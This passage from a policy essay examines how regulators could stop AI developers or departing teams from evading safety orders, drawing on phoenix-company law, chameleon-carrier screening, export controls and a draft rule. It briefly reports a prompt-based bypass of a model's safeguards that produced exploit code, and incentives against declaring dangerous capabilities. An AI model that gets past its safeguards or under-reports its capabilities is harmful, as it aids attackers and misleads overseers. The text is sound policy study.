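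Directors can also become personally liable for certain company debts, mainly sales tax, tax withheld from wages and employees' pension contributions. The tax office sends the director a notice and can start recovering the money after 21 days. If the company reported the debt more or less on time, the director can avoid the liability by putting the company into administration or liquidation within those 21 days. If the company did not report it in time, the director has to pay. Directors of struggling companies therefore have a reason to report early. The penalty doesn't cover debts to ordinary suppliers, so an unpaid bricklayer still has to rely on the liquidator.

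### Results in Australia

In 2018 the accounting firm PwC estimated for the tax office and two other agencies that illegal phoenixing had a direct cost of between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in 2015–16, according to the Australian National Audit Office. By June 30, 2026, the tax office's program against phoenix companies had billed them for more than A$3.26 billion and recovered more than A$1.44 billion, or about 44% of the amount billed.

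The yearly figures are less encouraging. In 2025–26 the program completed just over 420 audits and reviews and collected more than $190 million. In 2017–18 it had completed 340 and collected $190 million, up from $17 million in 2014–15. The director numbers and the ban on cheap transfers both came in between 2018 and 2026, yet the amount collected each year hardly changed. The new rules may have deterred many directors, leaving officials fewer large cases to find, or phoenix operators may have adapted and the officials' success rate stalled. We can't tell which from collections, because they measure how much officials recovered, not how many directors were deterred.

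The comparison with total harm is also rough. A year's collections equal about 4–7% of PwC's estimate, but that estimate is ten years old and includes losses to workers and suppliers as well as unpaid tax. The audit office concluded in 2019 that it was too early to tell whether the taskforce had made a substantial difference.

The audit is more definite that secrecy rules had held officials back. Australian agencies set up a forum on phoenixing in 2011, but the tax office could not tell the other members about its suspects until November 2014, when the government wrote the taskforce into the tax regulations. In 2017–18 the tax office shared information 687 times, and a single disclosure covered 4,412 companies and trusts connected to 110 people, an average of about 40 each. An agency that could see only one or two of a person's companies would have had little reason to be suspicious.

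### The UK's tools

British law limits the reuse of a failed company's name. Sections 216 and 217 of the Insolvency Act 1986 apply to anyone who was a director in the 12 months before a company went into insolvent liquidation. For the next five years, that person may not help to run a business with the same name, or one similar enough to suggest a connection. Breaking the rule is a crime and makes the person liable for debts the new company runs up while they help to manage it, so a supplier can sue them without waiting for a government agency.

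The rule also covers similar names. In 2003 the Court of Appeal held a Mr Ricketts liable for debts of the Air Equipment Company because he had been a director of the failed Air Component Company. The rule has exceptions, for instance for someone who buys the whole business from the liquidator and notifies the creditors. It is useful against directors who want to keep the old company's customers and reputation, but a director willing to choose a completely different name can avoid it.

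A court can also disqualify an unfit director from running companies for two to 15 years. Fair Tax Mark's *Five reforms to stamp out small business tax avoidance* calls the sanction "pitifully weak", because a banned director can run the next company through a relative or friend. This is a crime, but officials have to discover it before they can act.

Since 2020 the tax authority has been able to send joint liability notices to people whose companies fail repeatedly. The main conditions are these:

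- Within five years, the person was connected with at least two companies that became insolvent with tax problems, and also with a new company.
- The new company is in the same trade as the old ones, or a similar one.
- The old companies still owe more than £10,000 in tax, and this is more than half of what they owed to unsecured creditors.

The person then becomes liable for the old companies' unpaid tax and for tax the new company fails to pay over the next five years. As with FINRA's rule on brokers from expelled firms, officials can count past connections without having to prove a plan to evade anything.

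Finally, the tax authority can demand a deposit against future tax, called a security, from a company it considers risky, such as one whose directors left tax unpaid at their last company. A company that trades without paying the deposit commits an offence. In one project in 2020, officials used securities to protect £31 million in 103 cases, or about £300,000 each, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling tax evasion in high street and online retail* (2024). Livermore told Parliament in *Insolvency* (2026) that the government then set a target of £250 million a year by 2026–27. The tax authority passed it a year early, with £255 million in 2025–26.

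### How much the British figures can show

The UK has revised its estimate of the cost of phoenixism twice for the same tax year, 2022–23.

| Published | Estimated loss in 2022–23 | Share of all tax losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £570 million | 15% |
| 2025 | £836 million | 22% |
| July 2026 | £910 million | About 24%, if total losses were still £3.8 billion |

"Tax losses" here are debts that officials have given up trying to collect, so the 22% is a share of those debts, not of all tax. Even £910 million is only about 0.1% of the tax owed that year.

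HMRC's estimate of its losses to phoenixing rose partly because companies that failed during the pandemic took longer to enter insolvency, according to City AM's *HMRC loses over £800m to small business ‘phoenixing’*. HMRC's latest annual report adds that debts take time to become final. Its figure for 2023–24 is £750 million, down from £910 million for 2022–23, but it may also grow, as the 2022–23 figure has risen by 60% since it was first published.

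The disqualification figures are even harder to interpret. Between 2018–19 and 2023–24 the Insolvency Service disqualified 6,274 directors, but only seven of them, about one in 900, specifically for phoenixism. The agency told the National Audit Office that the offense has a precise definition and a high burden of proof, and that investigators often find more serious misconduct. For example, a director who abandoned three companies and also faked a pandemic loan application might be disqualified for the loan fraud. Some of the other 6,267 had probably run phoenix companies too, and neither agency knows how many. The seven cases are therefore a poor measure of how many phoenix operators officials removed, but they do suggest that proving phoenixism itself was seldom worth the effort.

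The Insolvency Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives much higher numbers. That year the agency completed 148 civil investigations into companies where it had identified abusive phoenixism. Its phoenix cases led to bans for 87 directors, the closure of 18 companies and five convictions. More effort surely explains part of the increase, but the 87 bans seem to include any that came out of a phoenix investigation, whatever the formal grounds, so the figure is probably not comparable with the earlier seven. The government has since promised £25 million over five years for 50 more staff.

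The tax authority also made directors liable for £97.7 million of their companies' tax in 2025–26. That total includes other kinds of avoidance and evasion, and some of it may not have been collected.

One London case shows how a phoenix company can escape enforcement even when officials know about it. From 2011 the tax authority received detailed warnings that some souvenir shops were using a succession of companies to avoid keeping proper records or filing accounts. By March 2020 it had started or considered 44 inquiries. Nine of them had brought in a total of £356,877, and officials had prosecuted nobody. Separate teams handled different taxes and usually looked at one shop at a time. They also dropped cases when a company appeared insolvent, so closing a company ended the investigation as well as the debt. A little more work would have shown that the shop was still trading through a new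 company.

### Trucking companies that change their identity

In August 2008 a bus crashed near Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people. Less than two months earlier, federal officials had ordered the owner's previous company, Angel Tours, to stop operating, but the owner had continued under the name Iguala BusMex. Americans in the industry call such a company a chameleon carrier.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, responded by investigating every new bus company and household mover that applied to register. But these made up only 2% of applicants in 2010. The other 98% were mostly freight companies, and the agency did not have enough staff to investigate tens of thousands of them.

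The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, worked out a way to screen them all by computer. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) describes the method:

1. Compare each new applicant's registration details with those of carriers already on file.
2. If they match an earlier carrier, check whether that carrier had a motive to disappear, such as a history of safety violations.
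3. Flag the applicant only if it has both a match and a motive.

The second step matters because many matches are innocent. A daughter may take over her father's yard and phone number when he retires, and two unrelated companies may rent space at the same depot. If the earlier company had a clean record, its owner would have gained nothing by hiding it.

The method flagged 759 new applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of the flagged companies, 18% were later in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

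### What a match can prove

If the 18% applies to the 1,136 companies flagged in 2010, about 204 of them had a severe crash and about 932 did not. These numbers are approximate because the percentage may also cover other years. If the regulator had treated a match as proof and refused to register any of the 1,136, it would have turned away between four and five companies without a severe crash for every one that had one. Turning away 1,136 applicants at random would have stopped about 68 companies that had a severe crash, given the ordinary rate of 6%, so refusing the flagged companies would have stopped only about 136 more.

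These are not quite error rates for finding chameleons, because a chameleon may never have a severe crash and an honest new company may have one in its first month. Finding out how many of the 1,136 were chameleons would have required investigating them all, and the regulator lacked the staff.

Screening also misses most of the companies that have severe crashes. If there were 50,000 applicants, the computer would have failed to flag more than 2,900 companies with severe crashes, and the flagged companies would make up only about 6% of all those with severe crashes.

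A match is still a good way to decide which companies to inspect first, because flagged companies are three times as likely as the rest to have a severe crash. An inspection takes an honest company a day or so, whereas a refusal puts it out of business, so officials should need much stronger evidence to refuse a company than to inspect it.

Since April 2012, the regulator has had a rule on what that evidence should be, section 386.73 of its regulations. The rule lets it order a carrier off the road for using a new identity to avoid an order, a fine or a bad safety record. Officials compare things such as the two companies' owners, managers, staff, addresses, vehicles and customers, and consider whether one company substantially continues the other. They can also merge the two companies' records, so that the new company carries the old one's violations. Unlike the successor tests that courts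 use for debts, this test was written for a safety regulator and doesn't depend on a sale or unpaid bills.

The regulator began testing the matching method in June 2013 and extended it to all new applicants in February 2016, almost four years after the GAO recommended it.

### Chameleon carriers in 2026

The problem persists. In April 2026, the CBS program *60 Minutes* cited data from the company Fusable indicating that chameleon carriers were four times as likely to be in severe crashes, close to the threefold difference the GAO found. Two months earlier, a truck had hit a van in Indiana and killed four people. The truck belonged to a network of carriers with multiple identities, according to Harriet Hageman's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers*.

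In February 2026, Representative Harriet Hageman, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the SAFE Act. U.S. Congress' *Safety and Accountability in Freight Enforcement Act* (2026) would require the regulator to test an automated tool for detecting applications from chameleon carriers, and to study how many of these carriers there are and estimate how many deaths they have caused. The GAO had pointed out in 2012 that the regulator did not know how many there were. The Wyoming Trucking Association says in Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *House Bill Seeks Crackdown on 'Chameleon Carriers'* that the bill also includes an appeals process. This is sensible because many flagged companies may be innocent.

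In May, House members added the SAFE Act to a larger highway bill, which still needed to pass both chambers (Hageman, 2026, *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors*). In September, *Federal legislation cracks down on chameleon carriers* (Betham, 2026) still described the SAFE Act as a proposal. By then the REVOKE Act had also been proposed, and *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) contrasted the two bills' approaches. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate certain carriers' registration numbers (FleetOwner, 2026, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*). This would be faster than proving a case first, but a mistake would stop an honest company's trucks at once.

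The regulator is also moving carriers to a new registration system, Motus, which should make it harder to apply under a false identity. Wolfe (2026) calls its start "rocky" in *What to expect from trucking regulations over the next 6 months*.

### Finding a restricted AI team

An AI regulator would have a much easier search. If 30 new companies a year could afford to train a model near the frontier, two officials could read about each one, find out where its founders used to work and call its investors. Businesses that sell or rent chips to these companies would also know them as large customers, except where the founders had copied the weights and needed few chips.

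A banned director would also find it harder to run an AI company through a figurehead than to run a roofing business that way. In roofing, the figurehead can sign the forms while the banned director gives the orders. An AI company needs experienced researchers on hand to work out why a training run is failing, and dozens of colleagues will know who they are. But these researchers may not appear in the register of directors or in the ownership statements that New York will require from large developers, because a chief scientist need not be a director or an owner.

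Matching on staff alone would flag too many companies, because experienced researchers come from a handful of developers and nearly every serious startup would match one of them. Officials would therefore rely mainly on the GAO's second step, the motive test. They could check whether the founders' old employer was under a safety order when they left, and whether they had worked on the restricted project. If 25 of the 30 startups employed people from leading developers but only three had hired from a restricted project, officials could investigate those three properly. If most leading developers were under orders at the same time, the motive test would also flag nearly every startup, and a rule for the whole industry would make more sense.

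The regulator would also need a legal right to see the relevant records before it had a suspect. Cloud companies may owe their customers confidentiality, and tax and securities officials have their own secrecy rules. Australia took more than three years to remove a similar obstacle, which is probably longer than a departing team would need to rebuild a model. The regulator should keep files on projects and people as well as companies, or an investigation could end when the company closes, as happened with the souvenir shops.

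### Laws that start with an unpaid debt

Finding the team is of little use if officials have no legal power to act on what they find. Suppose the 40 researchers from the earlier example, who left a developer that was under a safety order and took no files, raise $2 billion and pay all their bills. Their old employer is also financially healthy.

| Tool | What triggers it | Effect on the new company |
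|---|---|---|
| Australia's ban on cheap transfers | A company that is insolvent, or soon will be, gives up property for too little | None, since no property moved and the old developer is solvent |
| The UK's limit on reusing a name | An insolvent liquidation | None |
| Disqualification | Misconduct, most often at a company that failed | None, unless the founders did something wrong themselves |
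| Joint liability notice | Repeated insolvencies with unpaid tax | None |
| Security | A risk that the company won't pay its tax | None |
| The trucking regulator's rule | A new identity used to avoid a safety order or record | Possible under a similar AI rule, if officials could show that the new company continued the old one |

Phoenix law depends on insolvency because it exists to protect creditors, and a company that pays its creditors hasn't harmed them. A legislature adapting it for AI would have to make a safety order the trigger instead. For example, it could ban any transfer of restricted weights while an order is in force, even if the seller is solvent and the price is high. An AI version of the joint liability notice would resemble the staff count modeled on FINRA's rule, with an added test of whether the new company is doing similar work.

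Even the trucking rule would have to be changed to fit this case. When a chameleon carrier appears, the old company has usually stopped operating, and its trucks and drivers have moved to the new one. The researchers' old employer is still in business, which would be an obstacle under the trucking rule, as it is under the courts' mere continuation test. Regulators would have to judge continuity by the project rather than the company, as the UK competition authority did with Inflection's team.

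### Acting before the harm

Phoenix laws mostly work after the event. This can be good enough for debts, because a liquidator who recovers the money can undo the creditors' loss. Fines can also deter directors, but they have to be large if few are caught. Suppose a director can escape £100,000 of debt, with a one-in-ten chance of having to repay it and pay a fine. The scheme is profitable on average if the fine is less than £900,000.

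Neither argument works well for a dangerous AI model. If somebody uses a rebuilt model to make a biological weapon, no payment can undo the harm to the victims, and the damage could be many times what the company is worth. Smaller fines may not deter a well-funded company. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 1% of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations might cost. Recovering stolen weights is not a reliable remedy either, because other copies may exist.

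The more useful precedents are controls that apply before a company starts operating. A British company may have to pay a deposit before it trades, and an American trucking company needs a registration number before it drives. A license for large training runs, or a duty on data centers to check new customers, would work similarly for AI. The condition for starting a run should be a safety measure rather than a deposit, which would only make a dangerous run more expensive.

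However, stopping companies in advance makes false matches more expensive. On the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, a company that had already rented the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations would lose about $1.4 million a day while it waited, or $42 million in a month, which an honest startup might not survive. The regulator could avoid most of the cost by asking for the founders' work histories before the company signs a contract for chips, and by deciding within a week or two. To stop a company whose chips are already running, the regulator would need stronger evidence than a match, and the company would need an appeal that takes days instead of months.

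## Moving the work to another country

A license or a check on data centers applies only where the government behind it can enforce it, so a developer that dislikes a safety order may try to move the work abroad. Moving the whole company would mean relocating thousands of people and perhaps a million chips. The developer could instead stay where it is and have a foreign affiliate do the restricted work, for which the affiliate would need a copy of the weights and some rented chips. Some of the developer's staff could also resign and found a new company in another country, which may take little more than money for travel and an investor.

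The affiliate is usually the easiest to control, because courts in the home country still have authority over its parent. Around 1950, a Texan named Sidney Steele was stamping the name Bulova on watches in Mexico City, and some of them turned up in Texas for repair. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1952 that an American court could order him to stop, even though he did the stamping abroad. A court with authority over a developer could similarly order it not to train a model through a company it controls in Toronto.

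A US statute that bans "training" without mentioning conduct abroad might not cover training done in Toronto, because American courts presume that federal statutes apply only to domestic conduct unless Congress says otherwise. Companies do use foreign affiliates to get around national rules. *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (Atlantic Council, 2026) describes how QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company, set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers when Israeli export controls restricted its sales.

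### Could a leading American developer leave?

In an essay from February 2026, Redwood Research argues that the US president could stop a leading AI developer from moving abroad, and probably would. The argument runs like this:

1. To escape American control, the developer would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it kept using an American cloud company, the government could still put pressure on it.
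2. The president can block most of this without asking Congress. Shipping chips abroad counts as an export even if the company is only moving its own property. A 1977 law on economic emergencies, IEEPA, also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest.
3. The developer could not leave secretly, because hundreds or thousands of people would have to plan the move.
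4. If it left its American assets behind, it would fall behind its rivals.
5. Officials, Congress and the public would want to stop it.

The point about chips is the most convincing. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, far fewer than a leading developer needs. The developer could not easily buy replacements either, because American export rules also cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A November 2026 rule kept that worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

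The same rule added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted buyers and users with American headquarters. An American developer can therefore build a data center in Singapore without the new license. If it moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would apparently lose the exemption and need a license for its next shipment.

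Data centers abroad weaken the argument somewhat. The essay says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centers in the US, but it lacks good figures on where each developer's compute is. OpenAI announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi in 2025. A speaker in an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, suggests that developers might build abroad to get chips running sooner and to depend less on American politics, but that spreading out is practical only if building abroad is fast enough. A developer with a third of its chips in friendly countries would still need American approval to replace them, but it could keep working for a year or two.

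The legal power over money and intellectual property is less certain than the essay implies. IEEPA does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that the exception covers model weights too. The November rule formally removed model weights from the list of controlled technology, so a developer that copies its weights to a foreign affiliate no longer breaks a standing rule on weights. The Commerce Department can still restrict one company's models by letter, as it did in June 2026.

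Staff are the hardest to keep in the country. The US has no general power to stop an engineer from taking a job in London, and by the essay's own account, individuals could probably leave with their own money. Immigration law can even have the opposite effect, because canceling a researcher's visa would send their know-how abroad. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on AI policy might bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, the government approved 219 people for H-1B work visas at Anthropic.

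The government looks more willing to act now than when Redwood Research's essay came out, because in June officials cut off foreign access to two new Anthropic models three days after their release. But they reversed the decision within three weeks. A commenter on the essay thought the administration's leniency about chip sales showed that it might let a developer leave. The author replied that this was fair but weak evidence, because chip sales bring profits to American companies and the government can tighten the rules later, while making a developer come back would be much harder.

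The US would find it awkward to punish a move to an ally such as Canada or France. According to the essay, it would probably prosecute the company's leaders and cut off particular services rather than sanction the whole country. The US has pressed allies before, for example by threatening European companies that traded with Iran. After the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over American models a "kill switch". Europe therefore has more reason than before to welcome a developer, but it would still have trouble supplying the chips.

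The essay is persuasive about whole companies, so a regulator can treat a large developer's threat to leave as mostly a bluff. But blocking a departure depends on the president, whose main motive would be to keep America's lead in AI. A president who thought a safety order was driving the developer away might instead try to get the order lifted, which would keep the developer in the US but free it from the limit.

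### Why small teams are harder to stop

Little of this applies to 40 researchers who resign and found a company in Paris. In the earlier worked example, about 4,800 chips were enough after a year, so they wouldn't need to move a million. They could legally rent the chips from a European data center and raise money from European investors. Nobody would need to coordinate thousands of people, and news coverage might be brief.

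Work can sometimes move to a foreign company without anyone crossing a border. Mistral's three founders were working in Paris for Google DeepMind and Meta when they left to start a French company. Those American companies had already taken the know-how abroad by opening laboratories in Paris.

According to the essay, remembered know-how probably wouldn't let people who move keep up with the developers that stay. But when the danger comes from one known capability, a team that rebuilds it two years late still recreates the danger.

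The US can regulate some of the work its citizens and permanent residents do abroad. Since October 2022, they have needed a license to help make advanced chips at certain plants in China, wherever they live and whoever employs them. Congress could write a similar rule for training restricted models. It would bind an American who moved to Paris, but not a French colleague from the same San Francisco office who went home to France.

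### Rules that follow the product

A government can also regulate the models offered in its market, wherever their developers are based. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, so a company that trains a model in Canada and offers it to customers in Germany has the same duties as a German developer. It must also appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. The European Commission can order the company to withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

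The New York State Legislature's amended RAISE Act uses a similar test. It covers a frontier model if any part of the model's development, deployment or operation takes place in the state. A developer with no New York office is covered if it offers its model to people there. This kind of rule also works between American states, where there are no export controls. A developer that moved from New York to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its New York customers.

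Market rules are a poor way to stop a company from having a capability. A developer that trains a model abroad and uses it only for its own research has sold nothing in Europe, so the EU's duties generally don't apply. The New York act wouldn't apply either if the whole project stayed outside the state. Once the developer is ready to sell, these rules can require tests and safeguards, but by then the model exists and somebody may have stolen it.

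A new company also risks a smaller fine. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is 3% of revenue, or $600 million. For a startup with no revenue, the maximum is €15 million, and the European Commission may never collect it if the startup has no European customers or property.

### Comply, evade or withdraw

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), an article in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, looks at how companies and governments respond to one another. If countries' rules differ, companies can exploit the differences, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. If each country closes itself off to prevent this, companies have to build separate products for separate markets. Governments have to accept some of one problem to reduce the other.

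In a summary of the work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the process as a game with up to four moves. The government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government tolerates it or escalates, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. Finally, a company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market.

Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year in profit in a country whose new rules would cost $100 million a year to follow. Evading them would cost $20 million for lawyers and a foreign affiliate, plus a $500 million fine if officials found out. Evasion is cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 16%. If the government raises that chance to 30%, evasion costs an average of $170 million and complying is cheaper. Leaving would cost the developer its $400 million profit, so a threat to leave should not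 worry the government much.

Companies threaten to leave anyway. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and within days said it had no plans to leave. But Google and Meta did give up offering services in China rather than accept its censorship.

Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results worldwide:

- Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion.
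- They agree on common rules.
- One large market sets the standard for everyone, as the EU did when it made Apple switch its phones to USB-C chargers.
- Each country insists on its own rules, and companies build separate products.

The paper predicts that countries will insist on control over matters such as compute and cooperate selectively elsewhere. Its model does not give probabilities, and nobody has tested it against data on AI companies, but the export orders of 2026 fit the prediction well. If the prediction is right, a safety rule that needs every country's agreement will probably take a long time to adopt, and the countries with the largest markets or the most chips will have to act first.

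### Ships that choose their flag

The same contest has gone on much longer in shipping. A ship at sea is subject mainly to the law of the country where its owner registers it, and owners can choose the country. Many choose Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands, often for lower costs or lighter rules. Sailors call such a registration a flag of convenience. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker owned by an American oil company and registered in Liberia, broke up off the coast of Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil.

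European governments could not change Liberian law, but the ships had to use European ports. Under the Paris Memorandum, which those governments signed in 1982, inspectors check visiting ships whatever flag they fly. Inspectors can hold an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, and ships that fail repeatedly can lose access to every port covered by the agreement. Each ship also has a permanent number, so inspectors can still look up its record if the owner changes its name and flag.

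About one inspection in ten ended with the ship being detained in 2000, compared with about one in thirty in 2010. In Swedish inspection records, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff found 63% fewer reported defects at a ship's next inspection (*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, 2008). Some of the fall in detentions may have come from owners keeping their worst ships away from strict ports, as owners of old tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil now do.

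Port inspection works because a ship has to enter Rotterdam's port to deliver cargo there. Market rules can similarly apply to an AI company that wants Dutch customers. But someone who wants to attack Rotterdam's power grid can run the model in any country with a data center. To prevent that, governments have to control what the developer needs to build or run the model.

### Controls on chips, weights and services

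Export controls can do some of this. They cover different things to very different degrees.

| What crosses the border | American controls in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licenses for many destinations, including the five countries added in November | Chips already abroad |
| Use of chips over the internet | A license if a data center provides a large amount to companies based in China or certain other countries | Smaller amounts, and customers based elsewhere |
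| Weights | No standing entry on the control list; the government can send a letter to a named company | Every company without a letter |
| Use of a model over the internet | No standing rule | Foreign affiliates of companies that worry the government |
| Know-how | Deemed-export rules for technology on the control list | Sharing between Americans, and anything not on the list |

The second row is new. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the November rule should stop people from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. The rule classifies customers by where their ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

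Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of these chips. A team renting that many would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a run started two years from now could get the same result in about three and a half months. The threshold will need to fall to keep blocking the same capability.

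The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, even though the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI later suspended users connected to Alibaba because it suspected distillation. The Atlantic Council recommends tracking executives and owners from company to company, since the founders of spyware companies often reappear under a new company name.

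### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US controlled access to two models for 18 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

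The letter required a license before Anthropic exported or transferred either model, or let any foreign person use it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

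Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

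Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result. If it is correct, the order did little to keep the demonstrated ability from foreigners, who could have used Kimi instead. The order may still have kept Fable's other abilities from them.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The department had often sent companies private letters requiring licenses for particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth. Mayer Brown notes three earlier opinions in which the department said that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that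 some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the order before a court could settle the question.

On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners from the limits on Mythos, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick kept the option to restore the controls if Anthropic broke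 its promises.

The government had obtained safety commitments from a leading developer in less than three weeks, far less time than a new statute would have taken. But the letter restricted access to the models, so American staff could have gone on training a stronger one. It was also addressed only to Anthropic. If 40 American researchers had resigned that week and started a company in Seattle, the letter would not have covered what they built. If they had gone to Paris, the department would have needed another basis for acting, such as control over the chips they rented.

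### Manus

China has tried to reverse one company's move abroad. The startup Butterfly Effect began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and in March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports. That May it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies.

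Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities began an investigation almost immediately, though Meta said the deal was fully legal. By early May, China's planning agency had ordered Meta, on national security grounds, to undo the purchase.

Meta obeyed, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus announced that it would be independent again and would delete some users' data from the months under Meta. By September the three founders were back in charge. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Manus's future ownership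 was still unsettled and that the Chinese company Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

Incorporation in Singapore thus gave Manus little protection, even though neither the seller nor the buyer was legally Chinese. China probably had other ways to put pressure on them. Advertisers based in China brought Meta more than $18 billion of revenue in 2024, and founders who grew up in a country often still have family or property there. A buyer with no Chinese business might have refused to comply. The case makes it more plausible that the US would stop a much larger company from leaving, since China intervened over one worth $2 billion.

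The Manus case is weaker evidence that a state can keep people from leaving. Manus left China in 2025 and was still based in Singapore in September 2026. The Chinese order restored the founders' control of their company, but Manus's staff had already worked for Meta for months. Meta can delete files and return shares, but its engineers will remember whatever they learned from Manus's staff.

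## Testing a draft rule on six cases

The draft rule below combines the tools from earlier sections that best suit AI. The rule and its numbers are only illustrative.

1. Anyone who plans a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, or has a model that might pass the regulator's hacking test, must tell the regulator and let it test the model. The duty applies to companies of any size, with or without revenue, and to models they use only internally. The regulator can order a developer to stop a project until it has put certain safeguards in place.
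2. A stop order also binds any other organization that continues the project. The regulator must prove that the organization is trying to build the same capability. It must also prove that the organization has the project's code or weights, or enough of its team to carry on the work.
3. An organization must tell the regulator within 14 days once 5% of a restricted project's team has joined it within a year.
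4. Nobody may sell, license or give away a restricted project's weights unless the recipient first accepts the same limits in writing. The limits bind whoever holds the weights, even if they never signed.
5. A person is liable only if they knew of the order and arranged a move in order to evade it. Taking a new job is not evasion.

Part 1 has two triggers because either one alone would miss some dangerous models. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN calls this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large chip clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build something dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁵ gives the regulator some margin, but the regulator would have to keep lowering it. Pretraining loss would be a poor substitute because, as Kaplan notes, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

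The regulator runs the hacking test because a developer has a reason not to report a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 partly because the old version had discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a declaration could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Part 2 lets the regulator apply an existing order to a new company before the company trains anything. Part 1 already covers every developer in the country, but the regulator can't test a model that hasn't been built yet.

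### One order and six sequels

Suppose 300 people at one developer are building a model. In March 2027 an early version passes the hacking test. The regulator stops the training run until the developer can protect the weights from theft and prevent customers from using the model to attack networks. Any company that receives an order can appeal to a judge, who must decide within ten days.

| Case | What happens next | Parts that apply |
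|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 of the 300 start a company with $2 billion and no files | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | A rival with 1,200 researchers hires 240 of the 300 and licenses the code for $900 million | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | The developer goes bankrupt, and a buyer wants the weights | 4 |
| 4 | A foreign company that the developer controls trains the model on 10,000 rented chips | 2, 4 if it receives weights, and 5 |
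| 5 | An independent rival builds an equal model by December 2027 | 1, if the rival trains or sells the model in the country |
| 6 | 30 safety staff from the project found a more careful company with $400 million | 3, and 1 if they train a large model |

### Case 1: forty researchers and no files

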